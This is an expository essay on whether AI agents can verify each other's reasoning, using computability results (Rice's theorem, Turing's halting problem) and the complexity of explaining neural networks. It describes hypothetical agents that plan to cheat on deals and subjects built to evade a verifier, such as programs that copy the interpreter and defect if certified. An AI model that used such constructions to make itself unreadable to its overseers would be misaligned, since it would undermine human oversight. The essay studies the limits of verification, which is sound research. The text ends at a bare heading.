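# Could a superintelligent agent reliably interpret another agent's reasoning?

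## What would it mean for one agent to read another's reasoning reliably?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using billions of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training rather than from a programmer. Running the network on an input produces more numbers, called activations, and any reasoning the model does happens somewhere in these. Researchers mostly ask whether humans can read such numbers. They less often ask whether one AI could read another, and in particular whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could read an agent about as capable as itself. The answer matters for theories of cooperation between AIs, many of which assume that programs able to inspect each other can make deals they otherwise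 couldn't.

*Machine learning could be fundamentally unexplainable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most work on explainable AI is close to pointless. In the comments, one commenter described two AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) in a negotiation. Each can see the other's weights and activations, and has recordings that it can replay and analyse. They agree to a deal, but each worries that the other secretly plans to cheat. The commenter asked whether and how they could find out, and suggested that each could perhaps search the other's thoughts for a plan to cheat, or for a plan to form such a plan later.

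The subject is the agent whose reasoning is being read, and the interpreter is the agent or tool that reads it; in the negotiation, each AGI is both. An interpreter has full access if it can see, record and re-run the subject's code, weights and internal activity. This is a generous assumption. The LessWrong discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code* starts with the prior problem of how an agent could prove which program it is running. One participant, PaulK, pointed out that even good logs would show only that the agreed program is running, not that no other program is running beside it. The arguments below assume full access because they are meant to show that the reading fails even with it.

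Game theorists model a deal of this kind as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent either cooperates (keeps the deal) or defects (cheats), and must choose before seeing what the other has done. With one convenient set of payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by defecting (3 rather than 2 if B cooperates, 0 rather than −1 if B defects). The same is true for B, so two agents who cannot read each other's reasoning both defect and get 0, although they would each have got 2 by cooperating. Now suppose A cooperates only if it reads B's reasoning and finds that B will cooperate, and B knows this. B's incentive to cooperate then depends on how well A reads. If A reads well, B gets 0 rather than 3 by planning to defect, and 2 by planning to cooperate.

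### Having the weights and knowing what they do

Another participant in the first discussion saw little difficulty, because a program is an algorithm, a finite list of exact steps, and anyone with access to everything about an algorithm is "guaranteed to be able to know anything you want about it". On this view, if the subject has decided at time T to do X at time T+20, while promising Y, the decision is somewhere in its parameters, and an interpreter with access to them can find it. If the subject has not yet decided, the interpreter must simulate it, and success depends on how many operations the interpreter can perform between T and T+20.

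This confuses having information that determines an answer with knowing the answer. A 600-digit product of two large primes determines those primes, yet nobody knows a practical way to recover them with an ordinary computer. The commenter who had posed the case called the guarantee false, but correctly added that someone with a complete history H of what the subject has observed and enough computing power could run a copy of the subject on H and see whether it does X or Y.

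That doesn't help the negotiators much, for reasons the same commenter gave. A may lack the computing power to simulate B. If each agent's choice depends on the other's, no amount of computing power may be enough, because A's simulation of B would contain a simulation of A, which would contain another simulation of B, without end. A also cares about more than one H. It wants to know what B will do in any situation that comes up, but it can't simulate them all and may not be able to specify them. Finally, A either has no exact definition of cheating to check B's actions against, or has one that depends on long-term consequences that would take too much computation to simulate.

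The commenter was optimistic that these problems have solutions but proposed none. The other participant conceded that an interpreter too weak to run the subject has to infer its outputs some other way, which begins to look like the problem of explanation after all. The obstacles seem to me to differ in kind, because more hardware would help with a long list of situations but would not supply a missing definition of cheating.

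### One run, every run, and the reasoning behind them

A very small subject makes the distinctions easier to see. Suppose the deal concerns shipments of x units, where x is a whole number, and the subject runs this program:

1. Set the gain from cheating to 2 × x.
2. Set the penalty for cheating to x × x + 1.
3. If the gain is greater than the penalty, output "cheat"; otherwise output "keep".

Running the program on x = 5 is easy. The gain is 10, the penalty is 26, and the output is "keep". But that only shows what happens with a shipment of five. Covering every shipment takes some algebra. The penalty minus the gain is x² − 2x + 1, which equals (x − 1)², and a square is never negative, so the program never outputs "cheat". This is a behavioural property, a fact about what the subject outputs for given inputs, however it computes them.

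Still, the program evaluates the option of cheating every time it runs. This is an internal property, a fact about how the subject computes its outputs. A program consisting of the single line "output keep" behaves identically without that step, so no amount of testing from outside could tell the two apart.

Even if A cares only about its payoff, which is 2 or −1 depending on what B does, learning about B's internal properties is often the way to find out how B will behave. If the penalty in the program were x × x, without the added 1, the program would cheat on exactly one shipment size, x = 1, where the gain is 2 and the penalty is 1. An interpreter that knows the subject compares gains with penalties will look first where penalties are small. It also knows what to expect if penalties lapse altogether, even though nobody had planned to test that situation. kripken (2026) makes a similar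 point with a chess engine that someone wants to beat for money. Knowing that the engine plays chess, or having its keyboard and computer in front of you, doesn't help much, but knowing that it calculates only three moves ahead lets you set up a threat that takes four.

### What counts as reliable

An interpreter is sound if it never vouches for a subject that lacks the property in question. It is complete if it vouches for every subject that has it. In the game above, when soundness fails, A cooperates with a cheat and gets −1 instead of 0. When completeness fails, A turns away an honest partner, and both get 0 instead of 2.

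An interpreter can easily be sound by vouching for nobody, or complete by vouching for everybody. A fully reliable interpreter is both, and reaches its verdict with the time and computing power available before the deal has to be signed. That combination is difficult to achieve. In practice one might settle for less, such as an interpreter that is sound and works within those limits but often answers "don't know", and so loses some good deals.

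Reliability also depends on which subjects the interpreter has to be right about. Worst-case reliability covers every possible subject, including those built to fool the interpreter, while typical-case reliability covers most subjects from some population. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 shipment sizes drawn at random between one and a million, and passes the subject if every output is "keep". A subject that cheats on 1% of sizes passes about once in 23,000 attempts. The altered program, which cheats only at x = 1, passes 999 times in 1,000, so the tester works very well against careless cheats but is nearly useless against one who knows how it works.

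Max H, a participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code*, thought that a standard weaker than the worst-case one would be enough. He compared the problem to designing an airport checkpoint, which can work without its designers being cleverer than every smuggler if it makes smuggling more trouble than it is worth. Another participant, O O, replied that the risks at a checkpoint are familiar, whereas an agent that misreads an adversary may be eliminated by a method it had never considered. Max H agreed that the analogy fails for very adversarial agents or large gaps in power. Both positions are reasonable, depending on the stakes. A check that deters most cheats may be good enough when the most A can lose is 1, but if A can lose everything, A needs a check that is sound even against a subject designed to get through it.

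### Three things that "incomputable" can mean

In the same exchange, O O observed that a machine able to read human thoughts would presumably be far more powerful than the human, and asked whether anything could be that much more powerful than a superintelligent agent. O O suggested that the interpretability of sufficiently complex models may be incomputable. Max H answered that "incomputable" is a vague term, and that results from complexity theory often have less bearing on such problems than people expect. O O then offered two looser definitions: the computation would require more than the physical resources of the universe, or at least ten times the agent's own capabilities. Max H was right that the term is vague, because people use it for at least three claims that need different arguments.

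The strictest claim is that reading is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. We may still be able to answer the question for a particular program. For example, the three-line program above takes infinitely many inputs, and school algebra was enough to answer the question for all of them.

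A weaker claim is that reading is intractable: an algorithm exists, but its cost is believed to grow too fast with the size of the case for anyone to run it. Marcellino, writing on LessWrong, raised a doubt of this sort about the whole idea of superintelligences that cooperate by proving things about each other's source code. The "source code" will probably be a neural network and not something that suits formal proof, so it is not clear that the problem is computationally tractable. (One reply doubted that superintelligences would still be neural networks once AIs had been redesigning AIs for long enough.)

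Complexity theorists make "too fast" precise with a few classes of problem, usually defined for yes-or-no questions. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the case. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check that quickly, whether or not anyone can find it quickly.

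Suppose a subject takes in n yes-or-no facts about its situation, does a short calculation and outputs "keep" or "cheat". The question "Is there a situation in which it cheats?" is in NP, because a single run on such a situation proves that the answer is yes. Finding one by trial and error may take 2ⁿ runs. For n = 20 that is about a million, and for n = 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A wants to establish that the subject never cheats, but no one knows of a general kind of evidence for this that is quick to check.

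A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Searching for a cheating situation is NP-hard when the subject may be any such calculation. Most complexity theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, but nobody has proved it (this is the open question of whether P equals NP). NP-hardness describes the worst case, so many cases of an NP-hard problem may still be easy.

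The blog post *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023) suggests that if P equalled NP, the interpreter's job would get harder. A fast algorithm for the hardest problems in NP would find the smallest possible circuit for, say, the travelling salesman problem (plan the shortest round trip through a set of cities), but you would have no idea why the circuit worked. Ryan Williams replied that you could also find the shortest formal proof that the circuit does what you want, or of other claims about it, though you might not understand the proof. Williams's answer is nearly enough for A, provided a proof of manageable length exists, because A wants to know whether B will cheat, and a proof that checks out is just as useful to A if A can't see the idea behind it.

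The remaining claim is that an agent is no easier to understand than to run, so the quickest way to learn what it will do is to run it. Stephen Wolfram defends a version of this in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*. His argument rests on computational irreducibility, his term for when no shortcut can find a computation's outcome faster than carrying out its steps. He expects "limited pockets" where shortcuts exist, but no "general narrative explanation" of what a machine-learning system does.

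Simulation and exhaustive search require very different amounts of computation. O O's intuition grouped them together: reading an agent would take "brute force simulation/exhaustive search", as in bitcoin mining, and hence a system more powerful than the subject. Simulating B in one situation takes one run of B, which an interpreter with B's hardware can do. Searching every situation that n yes-or-no facts can describe takes up to 2ⁿ runs, so doubling the interpreter's speed lets it handle only one more fact. Extra speed doesn't help with undecidability, since the proof already allows the interpreter unlimited time.

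## Does undecidability rule it out?

The claim that no interpreter can read every agent starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops when it runs on a given input. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. Suppose an algorithm H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. D loops forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H's answer is, so H is wrong about D.

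### An agent that cheats only if a program halts

To carry this over to the negotiation, take any T and I and build a subject that does the following:

1. Simulate T running on I, with no effect on the outside world.
2. If the simulation stops, output "cheat".

This subject cheats if T halts on I. Otherwise, it stays in step 1 forever and never cheats. Suppose A had a perfect cheating-detector, an algorithm that takes any subject's code and always answers correctly whether it will cheat. Then anyone could find out whether T halts on I by writing this two-line subject and running the detector on it. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so A can't have such a detector. The proof holds whether A runs the subject, reads its code or does something cleverer.

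The argument depends very little on cheating, since step 2 could be any other behaviour. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1953. Suppose all possible programs are numbered, and φₙ is the function that program n computes. (φₙ may be partial, meaning that it has no output for some inputs, because the program may never stop on them.) The Open Logic Project's *Rice’s Theorem* gives the textbook version, in which C is any set of such functions. If an algorithm can decide for every n whether φₙ is in C, then C is either empty or contains every partial function that a program can compute. For A, C is the set of these functions that never output "cheat". Some programs compute functions in C and others don't, so no algorithm can sort all programs correctly.

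### Who concludes what

*Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a LessWrong post, applies this to agents that read each other. It responds to arguments about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about blackmail by a future AI, in which agent A analyses agent B's source code and learns that B has some property. By Rice's theorem, no A can do this reliably for arbitrary B. The author infers that an agent can't determine which decision theory (rule for choosing between actions) another agent uses, or even which one it uses itself, so the blackmail fails. The author suspected the argument was too simple and asked what was missing.

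*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), published in a peer-reviewed journal, gives the best-known version of the argument. Its proof uses the two-line subject, with "harm humans" as the second step. To apply the proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. They conclude that containment, which means stopping the machine exactly when it would do harm, is incomputable. The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, but the paper is more careful. It accepts that approximate methods might get the error rate as low as anyone likes, though never to zero. It also notes that people use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. Alfonseca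 and colleagues doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, also published in a peer-reviewed journal, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) examine inner alignment, which is whether an AI pursues the objective its designers gave it. They assume that the designers can already specify what they want with a judge function that passes or fails each output. Even then, no verifier can decide for every AI whether all its outputs would pass. Their informal proof uses an AI that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. They recommend that developers build AIs from parts with proven properties and make sure the AIs halt, instead of training an arbitrary AI and checking it afterwards.

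The most sweeping conclusion comes from a single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no verifier of a general AI can be sound, complete and tractable at once, and that better engineering won't change this. He relies on Rice's theorem where the possible inputs are unlimited, and on a different theorem where the hardware is finite. He also argues that a second AGI supervising the first would have the same problem.

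The mathematics behind Rice's theorem is settled, but people disagree about how much of it still applies when A is reading a particular B, has a deadline, and can answer "don't know".

### Every program, or the one in front of you

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) answered Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification. CSER compared this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

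CSER also challenged the inference from programs to superintelligence. An AI that could simulate any program need not do so, and its designers could build it not to run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program too, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do, so CSER wouldn't call them unpredictable in principle. It conceded that people are still hard to predict because nobody designed them to be predictable, but programmers can design predictable programs.

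Rice's theorem does not by itself show that B is unreadable, because undecidability applies to questions about infinite sets of programs, not to a question about a single program. If the question is whether one particular B ever cheats, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct algorithm, and the difficulty is knowing which.

That difficulty can still be severe. Suppose B works through the even numbers from 4 upwards and cheats if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and since nobody has proved it, nobody can prove that B will keep the deal. B could also search for a contradiction in A's rules of proof and cheat if it finds one. If A's rules are consistent, B never cheats. But Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so A can't use its rules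 to prove that B is harmless. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Gödel's theorem to argue that an AI can be safe without being provably safe.

Both of these subjects are contrived, and CSER noted that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Ordinary engineers have no reason to make that effort, but an agent that wants to be hard to read does. CSER didn't claim that advanced AIs will be easy to predict in practice, since complicated programs often have unintended consequences. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that the computational results make a general procedure for certifying AIs in open-ended use unlikely, but don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

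### Languages in which every program halts

One reply to the LessWrong post gave Coq and Idris as examples of programming languages that accept only programs that halt. Coq checks this before a program runs. Roughly, if a function calls itself, each call must work on something smaller than the last, so the calls eventually stop. Idris by default accepts functions that might never finish, but the programmer can ask it to reject them. Two AIs could agree to run only programs that pass such a check, and then neither would have to wonder whether the other's program halts.

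They would still have to wonder whether it cheats. Take any T and I again, and consider a subject that does this on day n of the deal:

1. Simulate T running on I for n steps.
2. If T has halted by then, output "cheat"; otherwise output "keep".

Each day's calculation is sure to finish, so a programmer could write this in Coq. But the subject cheats on some day if and only if T halts on I. A detector that could always tell whether programs in this language ever cheat would therefore solve the halting problem, even though every program in the language halts. Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. That is true of the neural networks they discuss because their input size is also fixed, but it fails when the subject can receive infinitely many different inputs.

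These languages leave it to the programmer to write programs that can be shown to halt. Coq can't decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so it rejects any program that isn't written in a way that lets its checker verify that it halts. This includes some programs that would have halted, which the programmer then has to write another way.

### Deadlines and finite machines

Most deals end at some point. If B has to act within t steps, A can run B on a given input for t steps and see what it does. The two-line cheater poses no problem, because if T hasn't halted by step t, B has missed its chance to cheat.

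A can in principle cover every input as well. If B reads at most one bit per step, it can read at most t bits before a deadline of t steps, so there are at most 2ᵗ cases to try. Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed verification methods that work only for restricted classes of program, arguing that a superintelligence would be written in a language able to express any algorithm and would take the state of the world as its input. A deadline limits how long a program runs, whatever language it is written in, so it applies to a superintelligence too.

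Melo and colleagues make this argument for neural networks. A standard network does a fixed amount of arithmetic in each of a fixed number of layers, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, a verifier can try all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge function to each output. They call the problem decidable but intractable. (For finite networks, NP-hardness replaces undecidability as the main obstacle.)

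Agents complicate this because they run a network over and over. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so in practice the software stops it after a fixed number of pieces. But if a program keeps calling the model, the whole system may again have no guaranteed end. Melo and colleagues would build in a counter that forces the system into a final state after a realistic number of steps. They suggest a limit of something like 2⁸⁰ steps, compared with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states of a million bits of memory.

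Even with a deadline, A can't always get its answer faster than B acts. *Free Agency and Determinism* recounts S. Lloyd's argument that a program can predict every decision-maker that works within a time limit, but that a version of Turing's trick restricts any general method for doing so. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026), a peer-reviewed conference paper, gives an exact version. A subject could run the interpreter on the question "Will this subject halt within t steps?" and halt at once if the answer is no. If the interpreter answered "no" with time to spare, the subject would halt within t steps, making the answer false. An interpreter that never gives a false answer must therefore either take almost t steps or answer "don't know".

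Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that finite hardware doesn't remove undecidability, citing a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem concerns finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. Here they represent possible configurations of hardware. A computer can check by exhaustive search whether a statement in first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists") is true in a given finite structure. But Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can determine, for every such statement, whether it is true in all finite structures.

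The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, one can write a statement describing a complete record of a halting run. The record is a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The statement requires that the first row be the correct starting state, that each later row follow from the previous one by the program's rules, and that the program have stopped in the last row. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if the program halts. So an algorithm that could recognise when no finite grid fits could also recognise which programs run forever, and no algorithm can do that.

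For any given m, A can find out whether the two-line cheater would cheat on a computer with m memory cells, because the computer has finitely many states. A need only run the program until it cheats, runs out of memory or returns to an earlier state. But deciding whether it would cheat for at least one value of m, however large, is the halting problem again, because any run of T that halts uses a finite amount of memory.

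So finite hardware helps A only if A can put an upper limit on B's hardware. Gumbau Mezquita thinks A can't, because a self-improving AI may move to any configuration next. This is a reasonable objection to a guarantee meant to last forever, but it is much weaker against a deal with an end date, because B could acquire only so much hardware by then, and A can use a generous overestimate as the limit.

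Once A has a limit, the obstacle is the computation required. Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking a single finite structure can be PSPACE-hard for the most demanding specifications, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. It follows that, unless P equals PSPACE, no procedure can check some of these specifications in polynomial time. He overstates this result when he adds that, under the same condition, no procedure is faster than exponential, because many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

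### What it costs to answer "don't know"

Rice's theorem rules out an interpreter that is sound, complete and always gives an answer. A sound interpreter that sometimes abstains is still possible, and a cheat can't use undecidability to fool it. A subject that makes itself undecipherable gets at most a "don't know", which the interpreting agent can treat as a refusal, though it will miss some good deals by doing so.

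Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never answers incorrectly, though it may abstain, and trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. A human-level system has some chance of solving every case for which a human has a provably correct solution. Their main proof is about whether programs halt, and they extend it to other behaviour, including whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful.

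For example, a subject G could run A's interpreter on G's own code, cheat if the interpreter certifies that G will keep the deal, and keep the deal otherwise. (G can do this because programs can be written to reproduce their own text.) If the interpreter is sound and always finishes, it can't certify G, because G would then cheat. So G keeps the deal. Anyone who trusts the interpreter can prove this in a couple of lines, but the interpreter can never confirm it. Training the interpreter to recognise G doesn't solve the problem, because that produces a new interpreter, and someone can write a new G for it.

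The gap also remains when a system gives probabilities instead of definite answers. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that estimates the probability that a program will halt and only has to be within 0.25 of the true value. If such a system always finishes, it always abstains on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

This problem could arise in the negotiation, because B can see A's code and so could contain a copy of A's interpreter. Panigrahy and Sharan remark that such self-reference may not be far-fetched for systems with general abilities. But if A cooperates only with agents its interpreter certifies, A loses nothing by refusing G. G keeps the deal only because the interpreter doesn't certify it, and would cheat if certified.

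The agent that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is a better example of a real loss. If the conjecture is true, that agent would have kept the deal, but both sides get 0 instead of 2 because A can't prove that it would. Such an agent could delete the search, as a Coq programmer rewrites a function that the checker rejects. An AI whose workings come from training may not be able to do that. It may be honest for reasons that nobody, including the AI itself, can turn into a proof. Neither Rice's theorem nor Panigrahy and Sharan's results estimate how common such AIs would be. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that a system subject to their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting cases.

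### Behaviour and the reasoning behind it

Rice's theorem covers only behavioural properties. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026), a preprint, gives the exact condition: if two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. The shipment program that compares gains with penalties and the one-line program "output keep" compute the same function, but only the first ever considers cheating. "Considers cheating" therefore fails the condition, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

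People who use Rice's theorem often miss that it covers only properties of a program's behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues state it too broadly, for any non-trivial property of a program, but anyone can decide whether a program is more than 100 lines long by counting. Melo and colleagues wrongly list "reaches a certain internal state" as a behavioural property. The LessWrong author's example also falls outside the theorem, because two decision theories may recommend the same action in every situation an agent meets. In another single-author preprint, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues against Alfonseca and colleagues that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained, so deciding this isn't necessarily impossible.

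This helps the interpreter less than one might hope, because questions about what a subject will ever think can also be undecidable, though they need their own proof. Suppose the second step of the two-line cheater is instead "form a plan to cheat, then drop it and output 'keep'". An algorithm that could always tell whether a subject will ever form such a plan would still solve the halting problem.

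Questions about what B is thinking now, such as A's question of whether B currently means to keep the deal, are easier in this respect. A recording of B's activations up to the present is finite, so any test that always finishes will give A an answer when run on it. But A needs an exact test for a plan to cheat, and nobody has written one, whereas the behavioural question can be tested by checking whether B outputs "cheat".

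A also can't test B's internals with a method that always finishes and flags every program that would ever cheat and no others. Such a method would be a perfect cheating-detector, which the halting problem rules out. Every test that always finishes must therefore miss some cheating programs or flag some honest ones, and A can choose which error to accept. For instance, A could refuse every program that contains an instruction to output "cheat". No cheating program would get through, but A would also refuse the shipment program, which contains the instruction but never reaches it. This test is useless for neural networks, because the final layer of a network that chooses between "keep" and "cheat" always has a place for both answers. A would have to refuse all such networks or work out from the weights which answers each one can actually give.

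## How hard is it to interpret a finite neural network?

If a neural network's inputs have a maximum length, A could in principle try every input, so the obstacle is time rather than undecidability. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different messages of 1,000 tokens each. That is far too many to try, so A needs a method that gets the answer from the weights instead. Complexity theory gives good reasons to doubt that any such method is fast for every network.

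### A logic formula built from neurons

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A ReLU neuron, which is a common and simple kind, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, or relu(t) = max(0, t). *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that networks of these neurons can carry out any logical calculation. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, relu(1 − x) is "not x", and relu(x + y − 1) is "x and y", because it equals 1 only when x and y are both 1. "x or y" can be built from these two, since it means the same as "not (not x and not y)".

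Suppose B takes in three yes-or-no facts, a, b and c, and its maker wants it to cheat exactly when this formula is true:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Each bracket is false in only one case, so a single neuron can detect its failure:

1. relu(1 − a − b) is 1 if a and b are both false, and 0 otherwise.
2. relu(a − c) is 1 if a is true and c is false, and 0 otherwise.
3. relu(b + c − 1) is 1 if b and c are both true, and 0 otherwise.

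A fourth neuron computes relu(1 − the sum of these three), which is 1 if no bracket has failed. B cheats when this output is 1, which happens in two of the eight possible situations: when a and c are true but b is false, and when only b is true.

Anyone can find those two by hand, but the same recipe turns a formula with 300 facts and 1,200 brackets into a network of 1,201 neurons, which is tiny by current standards. Asking whether B ever cheats is then the same as asking whether the formula can be true, which is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard. A method that quickly answered A's question for every network would also quickly solve SAT, so finding a cheating situation is NP-hard. The problem is still NP-hard for shallow networks, because the recipe uses only one layer of neurons between the inputs and the output.

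### Explaining a single decision

A might settle for less than a guarantee about every situation, and ask why B made one particular choice. Barceló and colleagues worked out the cost of several such questions for three kinds of model. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the last answer. A perceptron is a single neuron that weighs up the facts and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is the basic kind of neural network, with one or more layers of neurons between input and output. Here are their results, with the questions put in terms of the deal:

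| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k facts reverse B's choice? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle B's choice, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there any set of at most k facts that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Given these facts, in how many situations does B cheat? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

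"Fast" means in polynomial time. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked fast. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that complexity theorists believe are harder, because checking a proposed answer may require solving a coNP problem. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, rather than whether there is one.

The proof for the top row uses the problem of finding the smallest set of junctions on a road map that includes at least one end of every road. The network's inputs represent which junctions are chosen, and it outputs 1 if they touch every road. Starting with no junctions chosen, the smallest change that reverses the output is to choose the smallest such set, and finding its size is NP-complete.

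Neural networks do worst, or tie for worst, on every question, which fits the common opinion that they are the hardest of the three to interpret. But one question is NP-complete even for decision trees, the textbook example of an interpretable model. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability, and they note that they analyze only the worst case.

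If B cheats in 10% of situations, A can estimate how often B cheats by trying random ones. But this doesn't let A distinguish cheating in one situation in a trillion from never cheating. A fast method for approximating the number of situations in which B cheats, with a small relative error, would have to make that distinction. Such a method exists for perceptrons but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks.

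Depth makes some difference, though the table doesn't show it. If a further assumption from complexity theory holds and the weights are limited in size, the question about changing k facts is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

### Looking for circuits

These questions are all about which inputs lead to which outputs. Researchers who take networks apart usually look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons, along with the connections between them, and the hope is that small circuits do recognisable jobs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of this search for multilayer perceptrons, which are also a component of the transformers behind current language models. Three of the questions they formalised are:

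- Given an input, do some u neurons or fewer produce the network's output by themselves, with all the others switched off?
- Given an input, are there u neurons or fewer whose removal changes the output?
- Suppose someone records the network's activations on input y and copies some of them into its runs on other inputs. Can copying k neurons or fewer make it respond as it did to y?

All three are NP-complete. If the circuit in the first question has to match the network on every possible input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

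Some NP-complete problems can be solved quickly when one quantity in the problem is small. For example, an algorithm can solve the road puzzle in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the map, where k is the number of junctions allowed, so it can handle a large map when k is 10. Adolfi and colleagues show that the search for a self-sufficient circuit probably has no such algorithm, even if the network's depth, its largest weight, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and the size of the circuit are all small. They also show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest size as the user likes.

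They also found that some useful questions are easy to answer, such as which neurons respond strongly to every input on one list and weakly to every input on another. Running the network on both lists and comparing each neuron's responses is enough. If A had examples of B planning to cheat and of B planning to keep the deal, it could quickly find any single neuron that separates them. But A would first have to get the examples, and a neuron that separates the two lists may be responding to some other difference between them.

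Another easy task is to find a circuit that reproduces the output on a given input, along with one neuron that the circuit needs. If A removes neurons one by one in a fixed order, the output is intact at the start and destroyed by the end, so there is a point where the output is still intact but removing the next neuron changes it. A can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The remaining circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

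A may not need a small circuit. People prefer small circuits because they can't follow large ones, but an AI might be able to follow a circuit of a million neurons. It matters more to A that the circuit matches B on all inputs. A circuit that matches B on every input A has tried can still differ from B on the next one, and researchers have seen this often enough to call it an "interpretability illusion". Adolfi and colleagues explain these illusions partly by the fact that matching a network on all inputs is harder than matching it on known inputs.

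### Keeping to realistic situations

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) show in *Hard to Explain* that considering only realistic messages can make A's job harder, even though most of the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible messages are gibberish. To exclude unrealistic messages, A needs a way to detect them, which usually means a second model. For a broad family of explanations, they prove that the computational complexity of explaining the two models together is dominated by that of answering the same kind of question about the detector.

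Their example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. An explanation is a set of pixels that determines the tree's answer whatever the other pixels are. An algorithm can quickly find such a set with no superfluous pixels. But the set has to determine the answer for every image that contains those pixels, even a picture of a cat. Counting only images of digits requires a way to recognise them, which is harder than telling a 0 from a 1. That may well take a neural network, in which case finding the explanation becomes NP-hard.

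Let B be a program that always cheats, and let the detector use the formula network from earlier, so that it accepts a situation only if the formula is true. B is very simple, but deciding whether it cheats in any realistic situation is again SAT.

A can avoid this by using a fixed list of examples to stand for the realistic situations. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that some explanations of a model's overall behaviour can then be computed in polynomial time, even for neural networks. For instance, an algorithm can find a set of input features that determines the model's output with at least a chosen probability, averaged over the list. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so the algorithm can remove features one at a time until removing any other would bring the average below the chosen probability. When the explanation concerns a single decision,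 adding a feature can lower the probability, and the corresponding problem remains NP-hard.

The list protects A only if B is careless enough to cheat in a situation on it. A can discover such cheating by running B in that situation, and the explanation guarantees nothing about situations that aren't on the list.

### Sound, complete and fast

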